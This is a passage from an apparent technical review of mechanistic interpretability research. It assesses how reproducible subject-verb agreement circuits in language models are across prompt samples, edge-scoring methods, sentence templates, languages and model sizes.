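A search for an agreement circuit returns a list of edges that depends on the model, but also on the prompts, the method that scores the edges and the cut-off. Another researcher who studies the same model with different prompts may get a different list, even if both circuits have good faithfulness scores. Researchers should repeat the analysis to see how much the result changes before they name any part of the model as responsible for agreement.

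### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is again the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. If two circuits of 100 edges share 72, each has 28 of its own, so the index is 72 / (72 + 28 + 28) = 72/128 = 0.56. The index is stricter than a plain percentage, so these circuits would have to share 89 edges to score 0.8. The overlap of 63% to 95% that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between two halves of their data corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.46 to 0.90.

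GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if you count the three inputs of each attention head separately, and two random sets of 200 edges would have an overlap score of about 0.003. Almost any real search will exceed that, so finding more overlap than chance is a weak result.

### Variation between prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time, on the name task (indirect object identification) and on a task in which the model has to give a later year than the one in the prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients with EAP instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

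Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, so the noise alone does not make circuits unreliable. With 100 prompts, the average exact effect of a typical edge is uncertain by about 5% of its value, and the average EAP estimate by 10% or more. This uncertainty becomes a problem when many edges have averages close to the cut-off. For example, if the search keeps edges with an average score above 0.100, and dozens of edges have true averages between 0.095 and 0.105, chance largely determines which of them end up in the circuit.

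Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much the circuits change. They drew prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size. On average, such a set leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. They made 100 of these sets, ran the EAP-IG search on each and compared every pair of circuits. They also tried new prompts from the same generator, and paraphrases. The table gives averages over GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

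| New prompts | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 |
| Fresh prompts from the same generator | 0.790 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude from this that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism holds up better when the wording changes. But the rows are hard to compare. They did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which were too simple, and without the agreement task the bootstrap average is only about 0.43. The bootstrap circuits also disagreed with the full model much more often, on 66% of inputs for the name task in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 15% for fresh prompts and 16% for paraphrases. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the experiments probably differed in some other way too. The figure of 0.561 is a good reason to be cautious about single samples, but it does not show that paraphrasing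 matters less than resampling.

### Agreement circuits under different settings

Agreement circuits were more repeatable than the others. The third column below gives the mean overlap between bootstrap samples. For the last column, Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied the settings for estimating the effect of an edge, combining the estimates and choosing which values to patch in. They compared each circuit with the median circuit for that model and task. For every model and task, at least one setting reproduced the median circuit exactly, so the top of every range is 1.

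| Task | Model | Overlap between samples | Overlap with the median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.36 to 1 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.53 to 1 |
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.04 to 1 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.02 to 1 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.07 to 1 |
| Years | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.09 to 1 |

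For agreement in the Instruct model, the choice of estimator mattered most. Four settings used the same variant of EAP-IG, and their circuits scored between 0.81 and 1 even when other choices changed. The three settings with other estimators scored between 0.53 and 0.58. Because four of the seven settings shared a variant, the median was bound to favour it, but the gap still shows that two reasonable estimators can produce circuits that differ in a good part of their components.

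The agreement scores were high because the search kept finding similar circuits, but those circuits were poor substitutes for the model. In GPT-2 Small, nearly every setting returned a circuit with one edge, and the only setting that returned more (21 edges) did not include that edge. The Llama circuits had 16 to 28 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 80% of inputs. Researchers should therefore report repeatability together with faithfulness.

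Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Neither Llama agreement circuit meets this threshold, while the single edge in GPT-2 Small easily does. The threshold is useful for deciding when a result needs caveats, but it favours tiny circuits and weights trivial and crucial edges equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core.

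Another of their experiments shows signs of such a core. They varied the samples and settings together on the year task in GPT-2 Small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of the 330 circuits, so the search was far from random. But just seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

The choice of counterfactual also affects the circuits. When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word embeddings, the circuits changed with the amount of noise. Researchers who make a claim about agreement should therefore state which counterfactual they used.

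### Non-identifiability

Sampling noise can make circuits vary. If two edges have true average effects of 0.101 and 0.099, a small sample of prompts will often rank them in the wrong order, but a large enough one will rank them correctly. Circuits can also vary because of non-identifiability, which means that several explanations fit the evidence equally well, however much data there is. For example, if two redundant heads can each carry the plural alone, a circuit through either one reproduces the model's behaviour.

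Méloux, Portet, Peyrard and Silviu Maniu had demonstrated non-identifiability in 2025 in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. As Makou and colleagues recount, Méloux's team trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the team to check every candidate explanation. When the team first found a circuit and then interpreted it, several circuits made no errors, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they first proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. The number of valid answers grew dramatically with the size of the network.

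Two algorithms can compute the same function through different intermediate steps, and a network's activations may fit both. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

Unstable circuits can be a sign of non-identifiability, but noise can also cause them. In GPT-2 Small, the Jaccard indices sometimes clustered around several values instead of one. Méloux and colleagues note that this could happen because the search moved between a few distinct circuits or because a handful of edges were near the cut-off.

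Getting the same circuit on every run doesn't rule out non-identifiability. If heads A and B are redundant, ACDC might always remove A and return the circuit through B. The Jaccard index between runs would then be 1, even though the circuit through A is just as good. To find out whether two circuits are alternatives, a researcher has to run both and compare what they do.

### Different edges, same behaviour

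Makou and colleagues made this comparison with ACDC in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In both tasks, copying and agreement, they kept the rule the same and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a natural mix. They drew three separate sets of prompts for each band and for the mix, and extracted 75 circuits per task.

The copying prompts contained five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the sixth word. One agreement prompt was "The curtains near the scaffold", which requires "are". Its corrupted version began with "The curtain". The attractor always differed in number from the subject.

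On average, the agreement circuits kept 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model. When the researchers corrupted only the edges in the circuit, accuracy fell below 1%. This was far below chance because those edges now carried the wrong grammatical number.

The next table covers the three frequency bands in which the nouns had the same mix of lengths.

| Model | Average edges | Overlap, different bands | Overlap, same band, new draw | Transfer efficiency |
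|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-160M | 99 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 133 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 151 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 386 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Comparing one circuit for rare nouns with one for common nouns gives only weak evidence that a model handles rare nouns in a special way. In the largest model, two such circuits differed in about 30% of their edges, but circuits from two draws within the same frequency band differed nearly as much. In Pythia-410M, the same-band circuits differed more than the rare and common ones. Even a second run with the same prompts and random seed changed the result, with one circuit in the largest model going from 405 edges to 429.

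Transfer efficiency shows whether the edges found for only one band are really specialised. The researchers started with the edges common to all bands and added those found for only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other bands) / (gain on the edges' own band)

An efficiency of 1 means that the edges help equally on all bands, while specialised edges would score near 0. For copying in Pythia-1.4B, band-specific edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, so the efficiency was 0.97. The same number of random edges added one point. For agreement, efficiency ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant advantage for circuits on their own band, of 1.9 points.

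#### Edges that recur

Makou and colleagues also built circuits from the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. For agreement, these circuits had 28 to 367 edges and recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the original circuits' accuracy, averaged within each model. The figure can exceed 100% because some of the discarded edges slightly reduced accuracy.

Edges that appeared in all five conditions did much worse. For copying in Pythia-1.4B, they recovered only 14% of the accuracy. Redundancy can explain this. If the circuits from some runs include a route through head A and those from other runs include a route through head B, keeping only the edges found in every run discards both routes. A majority vote keeps the more common route, but it can also fail, since with three interchangeable routes each may appear in fewer than half of the runs. The researcher therefore has to test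 whether the combined circuit works.

The agreement study was smaller than the copying study. For copying, the team also swapped activations between frequency bands, which they did not do for agreement. In all models but the smallest, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, just as it did within a band. Another limitation is that ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every word position at once. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions, and the transfer test would not detect the difference.

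#### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These results depend on testing only the edges the search selected, which Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. The looser source-level evaluation also keeps the selected components' other outgoing edges.

In the copying task, the edges common to all five conditions scored 12% to 62% at the edge level and 51% to 99% at the source level. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Source-level scoring can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It also gives identical scores to two circuits with different edges but the same source components, which hides the variation the researcher is trying to measure. Makou and colleagues did not measure the gap for agreement.

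#### A control with two known mechanisms

High transfer would mean little if the test always gave that result, so Makou and colleagues checked this by training ten small transformers to follow two rules. With one cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word after it. With the other cue, it had to ignore the context and give an answer from a memorised table.

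Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. In one, removing the attention heads in the upper three layers reduced copying from 100% to 0% but left the table intact. The team then searched for circuits in these six networks. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

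This makes the high transfer in the agreement study much more convincing. But the control involved a clean division between attention and MLPs. It is less certain that the test would detect a subtler one, such as a division between two groups of attention heads that both carry grammatical number.

### When circuits differ in function too

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports an apparently opposite result. The EU's AI Act prompted the study, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. Circuits can hardly serve as that documentation if two competent analysts would produce different ones.

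Mahale varied seven choices: the edge-scoring method, the replacement values, the kind of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the cut-off, the prompt variant and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published code. Mahale applied 15,840 combinations to the name task in GPT-2 Small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were most involved and how many components took part.

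Two analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. The median Jaccard index was 0.04. Mahale also checked whether circuits were right and wrong on the same examples, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

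The result was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and offers this as an answer to Makou and colleagues.

#### Circuit size and quality

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. Mahale's circuits had from 10 to 10,000 edges. A third had 10, and more than a quarter had 10,000. The overlap between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't exceed 0.001, even if the larger one contains the smaller. The circuits differed in size in about four fifths of all pairs, so the low overlap is weak evidence about mechanisms. When Mahale held size fixed, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes.

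The circuits also differed in quality. In all but the smallest model, every copying circuit that Makou and colleagues extracted kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. This is probably because of the choice of metric. Just over half of the surviving analyses used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour degrades when the circuit is removed, and ten edges can easily be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. Two circuits that choose at random will disagree on about half of the examples, whatever the full model does.

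#### Accuracy and shared mistakes

Kappa stayed near zero even for the largest circuits, so size and quality cannot explain everything. These circuits were right on about 95% of examples and agreed on 92%, but they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% even if their mistakes were unrelated. At that accuracy, kappa depends almost entirely on whether a few mistakes happen to coincide.

The copying circuits give similar results by this standard. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, which Makou and colleagues count as evidence of a shared function. The circuits' average accuracy was 88% to 96%, depending on the model, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples if their mistakes were unrelated. The two studies reach different conclusions partly because one emphasises how often circuits succeed on each other's data and the other which examples they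 fail on.

Neither measure is enough to determine whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Two circuits can be equally accurate but perform different computations, and they can make unrelated mistakes even when they perform the same one, since the corrupted values outside each circuit may cause some of those mistakes.

#### Changing the words or the method

Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words and kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale mainly changed the method. In Mahale's data, fixing the sample of prompts lowered the rate of conflicting statements by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it from 73% to 59%.

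Makou and colleagues also found that the method affected the result when they repeated the copying study with EAP-IG. The EAP-IG circuits were the same size as ACDC's, but the two sets had a Jaccard index of only 0.28 to 0.60. The EAP-IG circuits had an accuracy of 2% to 24%, compared with 42% to 96% for ACDC's.

The results are largely compatible. New prompts mostly replace some edges with others that work equally well, while a new method can change which part of the model the competence is attributed to. Mahale has not shown that accurate circuits of similar size differ in mechanism. But even at a fixed size, more than a quarter of pairs differed in which layers mattered most, which is a good reason not to attribute competence to a layer based on one method alone. A direct test would measure transfer between accurate circuits of equal size found by different methods. Neither study included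 this test, and Mahale's covers only one model and one task, which was not grammatical agreement.

### Votes with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, formalize the idea of keeping recurring edges. They delete each prompt with probability p, run an ordinary search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. The method certifies an edge as part of the circuit if the search includes it with a probability above a threshold τ, and as outside the circuit if the search excludes it that reliably. It leaves all other edges undecided and drops them from the circuit.

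With 99.9% confidence, the decision about a certified edge will stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. With p = 0.99, r rises to 59, but each search then uses only about 1% of the prompts, so the original set has to be large.

Anani and colleagues tested the method with EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small, on the year task and on two versions of the name task. They compared the circuits at the sizes where each performed best. The certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones had 38% to 75% fewer edges. On prompts from a different distribution, the certified circuits did as well or better with 2% to 80% fewer edges. The researchers tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best settings, so these reductions may be somewhat overstated.

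The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts, not changes to the scoring method, which mattered far more than the sample in Mahale's data. It also does not show that the circuit is the only one. If heads A and B are equally good, the method will certify B's edges if the search always picks B, but drop both if the search alternates between them. No one has yet applied the method to agreement.

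### A procedure for agreement claims

For a claim about agreement, these results suggest the following steps:

1. Before searching, write down the sentence that the analysis is meant to support, the main settings and the reasonable alternatives to them.
2. Resample the prompts at least 100 times. With gradient methods this is cheap, because the researcher can store the scores for each prompt and resample those. ACDC has to run again each time, and the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more.
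3. Repeat the search with other scoring methods, replacement values, metrics and cut-offs. Compare circuits of similar size.
4. Keep the edges that recur in most runs, and test the resulting circuit at the edge level on new prompts.
5. Run each circuit on the data from the other runs. Add the edges that are specific to one run to the common core, and compare the gain with that from random edges.
6. Report the spread of circuit sizes, accuracies and Jaccard indices as well as the averages.

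The overlap and the transfer test are most informative together:

| Overlap between runs | Accuracy on one another's data | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The search reliably finds these edges, and they are enough for the task under these settings |
| Low | High | The recurring edges are good candidates for the mechanism, and many of the others may be interchangeable |
| Low | Low, but high on their own data | The circuits may use different mechanisms |
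| Low | Low, even on their own data | The circuits are too poor to compare |

The researcher should also report how many of the analyses support the sentence from the first step. Mahale proposes a similar rule for official documentation: the most common statement must hold in at least 80% of reasonable analyses, or 95% under a stricter version. On the name task, the most common statement held in 41%. For agreement, readers would learn far more from "the same head carried the subject's number in 85 of 100 analyses" than from a diagram of one circuit, provided that the researcher lists all 100. The count would still apply only to the kind of sentence in the prompts, because none of these steps tests a new template.

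## Testing the claim on new words, sentences, languages and models

The English rule of subject-verb agreement applies to every noun and verb, including nouns a speaker has just learned. A claim that part of a model implements this rule should therefore hold for sentences the researcher did not use to find that part. Researchers can test the claim on cases that differ increasingly from the original ones, starting with new words and moving on to new sentence patterns, related constructions, other languages and other models. If the claim fails one of these tests, the original result may still be sound, but it covers less than the researcher thought.

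### New words

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compares activation patching with DAS on old and new material. It studies filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" (the filler) fills an empty place later in the sentence (the gap). In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the gap comes after "liked", where an object would normally go, so the sentence can end there. "The man knows that the teacher liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object such as "her". Kumon and Yanaka swapped activations between such pairs, mostly in Pythia 1B, and measured how the model's preference between a full stop and "her" changed.

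Kumon and Yanaka drew the training sentences and one test set from the same vocabulary, and a second test set from entirely different words. Activation patching gave much the same pattern of scores on both test sets. The directions DAS learned did not carry over to the second set, even when the researchers varied the learning rate and the length of training. They conclude that DAS had probably overfitted to its training sentences.

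That is a fair warning about DAS, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the second test set also used a different template for each construction, so the new sentence patterns, rather than the new words, might have caused the failure. Second, patching cannot overfit, because it has no trained parameters and copies a fresh activation from every new pair. Its steady scores show that the same components matter in both sets, but the test for DAS was harder because one fixed direction had to work for every pair.

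DAS has done better on agreement. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained directions on openings like "The man near the cabinet", which the model had to continue with "is" or "are", and then tested the same directions with "has" and "have". The directions still worked, so they did more than make the word "are" more likely. The results were also clearly better than when the researchers paired the same openings with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". For filler-gap sentences, the advantage over unrelated words was mostly not statistically significant.

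This test changed only the verbs, but Makou and colleagues changed the nouns and found that agreement circuits transfer between rare and common nouns. A stricter test would use irregular plurals such as "children", on which a mechanism that only detects a final "s" would fail, or invented nouns that the prompt introduces ("one wug, two wugs").

### New sentence patterns

Méloux and colleagues had found that rephrased prompts can give different circuits, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher investigated why. They used 15 sentence patterns for agreement, each in a singular and a plural version, and searched GPT-2 Small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences.

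They scored the edges with CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG that weights each gradient by the distance the activation moves. They prove that when the output is the sum of several paths' contributions, CEAP always gives a higher score to the path that contributes more. EAP-IG can get this order wrong. In their counterexample, one path contributes 0.67 and another contributes 1. CEAP gives the paths exactly these scores, but EAP-IG gives them 1.11 and 1. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't affect the order.) Across new samples of sentences, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. They were not consistently more faithful, though, because the contributions of paths in a real model don't simply add up.

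The templates for agreement fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher infer that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the same task in countless templates. They add that a researcher who alters a circuit cannot predict the effect on untested templates.

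The evidence doesn't show that a complete circuit is out of reach, because the 30 templates produced only two groups. If new templates keep falling into the same two groups, a pair of circuits, or one larger circuit that contains both, would cover them all. To support the inference, the team would need to add templates and find that new groups keep appearing.

The two groups may also simply reflect where the subject falls in the prompt. In six of the 15 patterns, the subject of the next verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent". In the other nine, more words follow the subject. If the groups match this division, the difference may come from the extra step of moving the subject's number to a later position, as it may in Finlayson and colleagues' results. But the near-zero overlap would suggest that the model also chooses the verb through different edges.

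#### Running one template's circuit on another

Makou and colleagues showed that different edges can perform the same function, so the decisive test is to run the circuit from one group on sentences from the other. Wu, Tonin and Cevher report this test for a single pair of sentences. The table gives the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Run | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
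|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on this sentence | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other sentence | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, about ten times as many as two random circuits of these sizes would. The circuit from the second sentence works fairly well on the first, but the circuit from the first fails on the second. The team reads the score of −0.224 as a sign that the borrowed circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. But all edges outside the circuit take their values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so an empty circuit would also leave the model preferring the wrong form. The team does not give the score for the corrupted prompt, so the borrowed circuit may have pushed the model the wrong way or done very little.

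Either way, transfer failed in one direction and mostly worked in the other. One pair is far too few to tell whether GPT-2 Small has two agreement mechanisms. Running Makou and colleagues' transfer test with templates instead of frequency bands would be a much better way to find out.

#### Sparse training

Wu, Tonin and Cevher also tried a possible remedy, which was to use models in which most weights are zero. Gao and colleagues had trained such models and found that the circuits for particular tasks became smaller. With so few connections, a model might have to use the same circuit for every template.

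The available models were trained on computer code, so the team used two coding tasks: choosing the right closing quotation mark and telling "else" from "elif". They compared an ordinary model with a sparse model of similar quality, in which 3.7 million of the 110 million weights were non-zero. On the quotation task, circuits for different templates overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On the other task, the average was 0.39 in both models.

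The sparse models with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between templates. But the overlap between the two unrelated tasks also rose, so the models may just have reused more components for everything. Sparse training therefore did not give these models a single circuit per task. Nobody has tested sparse training on agreement.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. This would help an engineer who wants to know where an edit will work, but not a researcher testing a claim about grammatical competence, because any circuit would cover its whole task by definition. The researcher has to take the rule of English agreement from linguistics and then find out how much of it the circuit covers.

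### Other constructions

Linguists treat questions, relative clauses and several other constructions as filler-gap dependencies. Kumon and Yanaka tested whether Pythia 1B also processes them in the same way. They patched the model's attention heads and MLPs on seven constructions, including embedded questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the man that the boss scared".

In all seven, a few heads in the middle layers moved most of the information about the filler to the final word. The main ones were heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, counting from zero. The same heads stood out in 20 natural sentences. A control task, in which the model matched a capital to its country over a similar distance, gave a different pattern.

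Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald had already reported shared structure across English filler-gap constructions in 2025, using DAS on the residual stream. Kumon and Yanaka point out that different heads could leave similar information in the stream, so a shared direction there does not prove that the heads are shared. Their own results provide the missing evidence about heads for the constructions they tested.

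#### The same heads and agreement

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the activations of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also rose, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause with a distracting noun came before the verb. It rose noticeably on other kinds of grammar too, including the use of words like "any" and which noun "herself" can refer to. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same change raised Gemma 3 1B's accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9% (guessing gives 50%).

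Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may process hierarchical sentence structure in general. The heads might also do something simpler, such as carrying information about an earlier word past the words in between. In either case, a researcher might have called them agreement heads or question heads, depending on which kind of prompt was used to find them. A component that generalizes across examples of agreement may therefore still not be specific to agreement.

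#### A category without a shared mechanism

The patching results were quite different for negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation, a question or a similar context. A sentence can start with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". Kumon and Yanaka compared eight contexts that allow such words. After "no", some of the important attention occurred in earlier layers than in other contexts. The most important components also differed in conditionals with "if" and in superlatives.

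They conclude that the model has no single mechanism for these words, perhaps because the rule depends on meaning as well as structure. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of score patterns, and components with different scores might still be interchangeable. Even so, the contrast with filler-gap sentences is informative, because both categories are well established in linguistics and only filler-gap sentences showed a common pattern. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model handles "agreement" with one mechanism just because grammar books treat it as one topic.

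The frequency of a construction affects when a model learns it. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is...") in one collection of English text. In Pythia 1B, the patching scores for embedded questions came close to their final level after 4,000 training steps, while those for pseudo-clefts were still lower after 10,000. By the end of training (143,000 steps), the model used the same mechanism for both. Researchers who test a partly trained model could therefore infer two mechanisms where the finished model has one.

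### Other languages

A multilingual model could learn agreement separately for each language or use one mechanism for several. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the method of Finlayson and colleagues to English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They studied a multilingual version of BERT and the next-word predictor XGLM. In each model, the effects peaked in roughly the same layers across languages.

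The neurons themselves had less in common. The researchers compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each language and sentence structure. The overlap between languages was statistically significant throughout XGLM but rarely in multilingual BERT. Even in XGLM, it was much lower than the overlap between structures within one language, so the researchers concluded that most agreement neurons were language-specific. To check whether these neurons were specific to agreement, they also looked for the neurons behind common word pairs such as "police officer", and found almost none of the agreement neurons among them.

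Thirty neurons are about 0.1% of the 25,600 in XGLM, so this comparison could easily miss a signal that is spread more widely. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) searched for attention heads and directions instead, and found much more sharing between languages. In Gemma 2B, one attention head (head 7 in layer 13) writes the subject's number into the residual stream along a single direction in both English and Spanish. A neuron in the MLP of the same layer responds to this signal, promoting plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

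Ferrando and Costa-jussà computed the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. When they subtracted the direction for sentences with plural subjects, it switched to singular verbs. The most likely next words other than verbs mostly stayed the same, so the change had not simply disrupted the model. This is good evidence that one direction carries number in both languages in this model, at least for the sentence patterns they used.

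#### Twenty-nine languages

English and Spanish are both European languages and share a lot of vocabulary. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in six models from five families, across 29 languages. Twenty-four of the languages mark the subject's person or number on the verb, English does so only in the third person singular, and four do not in the contrasts the team tested.

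For each language, the team mapped how strongly each head affected the verb form and correlated the maps. The maps for languages with agreement were more similar to one another than to those for the four languages without it. The English map was closer to those of the languages with agreement in the third person singular, where English verbs change form, than in other cases. This suggests that the models use the same heads where languages share a grammatical operation. The general importance of those heads would not explain this pattern.

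The prompts limit what we can conclude about ordinary sentences. They had the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", translated into each language. A model might complete them by recalling conjugation tables from its training data, and might use other heads to choose the verb after "The keys to the cabinet". The maps also ignored the sign of each effect, so a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another would count as a match.

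#### Similar grammar, more transfer

Boguraev and colleagues used ordinary sentences and a stricter test, in which a direction trained on one language had to change the verb in another. They tested three constructions in a total of 15 languages, including agreement in 12, using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The directions transferred between languages significantly better than they did to unrelated labels or to other constructions.

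Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar grammar. For number agreement, an increase of one standard deviation in the grammatical distance between two languages lowered the transfer score by 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the position in the sentence. Some languages were hubs, meaning that directions transferred well both to and from them. For agreement, how strongly a language acted as a hub correlated at 0.59 with its similarity to the other languages, but at only 0.23 with its amount of training text. Boguraev and colleagues treat these correlations as suggestive because the sample of languages was so small.

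It is still uncertain whether grammar itself drives the transfer. All 12 agreement languages are Indo-European, and those with similar grammar also tend to share word roots and tokens. The team found that several of these similarities are correlated, but had too little data to separate their effects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' comparison of units across 57 languages has the same problem. Adding unrelated languages with similar agreement systems would help.

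Transfer also does not show that the model uses the same complete mechanism for two languages. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual form for two of something as well as a singular and a plural. A direction learned from English might shift Arabic verbs between singular and plural without revealing how the model handles the dual. The evidence supports saying that a direction carries number in several related languages, but not that it is universal.

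### Other models

A claim that covers several models has to be about what a component does, because head 7 in layer 13 of Gemma 2B has no exact counterpart in another model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that head 6 in layer 22 of Gemma 7B and head 3 in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B also write the subject's number. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the model's preference between Spanish verb forms when the subject was plural, but only weakened it when the subject was singular. All three models come from the same developer and have similar designs.

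Kumon and Yanaka found a shared filler-gap mechanism in three sizes of Pythia and two of Gemma 3, the largest with 12 billion parameters. In models with more layers, the mechanism operated in earlier layers. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which have the same number of layers but different widths, showed similar patterns. Tigges and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly for such stability in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.

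#### Copies from different random seeds

Comparing two models that differ only in their random starting weights is the cleanest test of whether a mechanism depends on chance. Duan and colleagues' copies of GPT-2 Small had matching layer profiles but different top units. The difference in units is weak evidence that the mechanism depends on chance, because units with the same index do not correspond between copies.

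For agreement, a researcher could search each copy for the head that writes the subject's number, then compare what those heads attend to and which later components use their output. To test a direction, the researcher could fit a rotation between two copies on general text, rotate the direction from one copy into the other, and check whether it changes the verb there. The text used for fitting must exclude agreement sentences, because otherwise the rotation could be fitted to the very result being tested.

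#### From small models to frontier models

Most causal studies of agreement use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Han and colleagues studied models with up to 123 billion, but they looked at which neurons are necessary for several grammatical tasks and did not trace how grammatical number reaches the verb. The companies that make the most capable models generally keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot patch those models.

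Claims about particular components do not extend to frontier models. It is a reasonable hypothesis that in any large transformer some heads carry number forward and later MLPs turn it into a verb form, because this has held up across several model sizes and families. But the details appear to change with size. In larger models, Finlayson and colleagues found more spread-out effects, and Makou and colleagues found bigger agreement circuits. A frontier model may have many more parallel routes, so ablating a few heads would reveal less than it does in GPT-2 Small. Boguraev and colleagues found no significant overall effect of model size on transfer, but their range of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters is too narrow to extrapolate from.

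### Can causal theory predict what will generalise?

Testing every word, template, language and model is impossible, so it would be useful to know in advance which claims will hold. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can help. Pearl's ladder is only part of their argument, since it shows what kind of evidence a claim needs but not how far the result extends. They also ask researchers to do three things:

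- state the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as a head's average effect on verb number in a given kind of sentence
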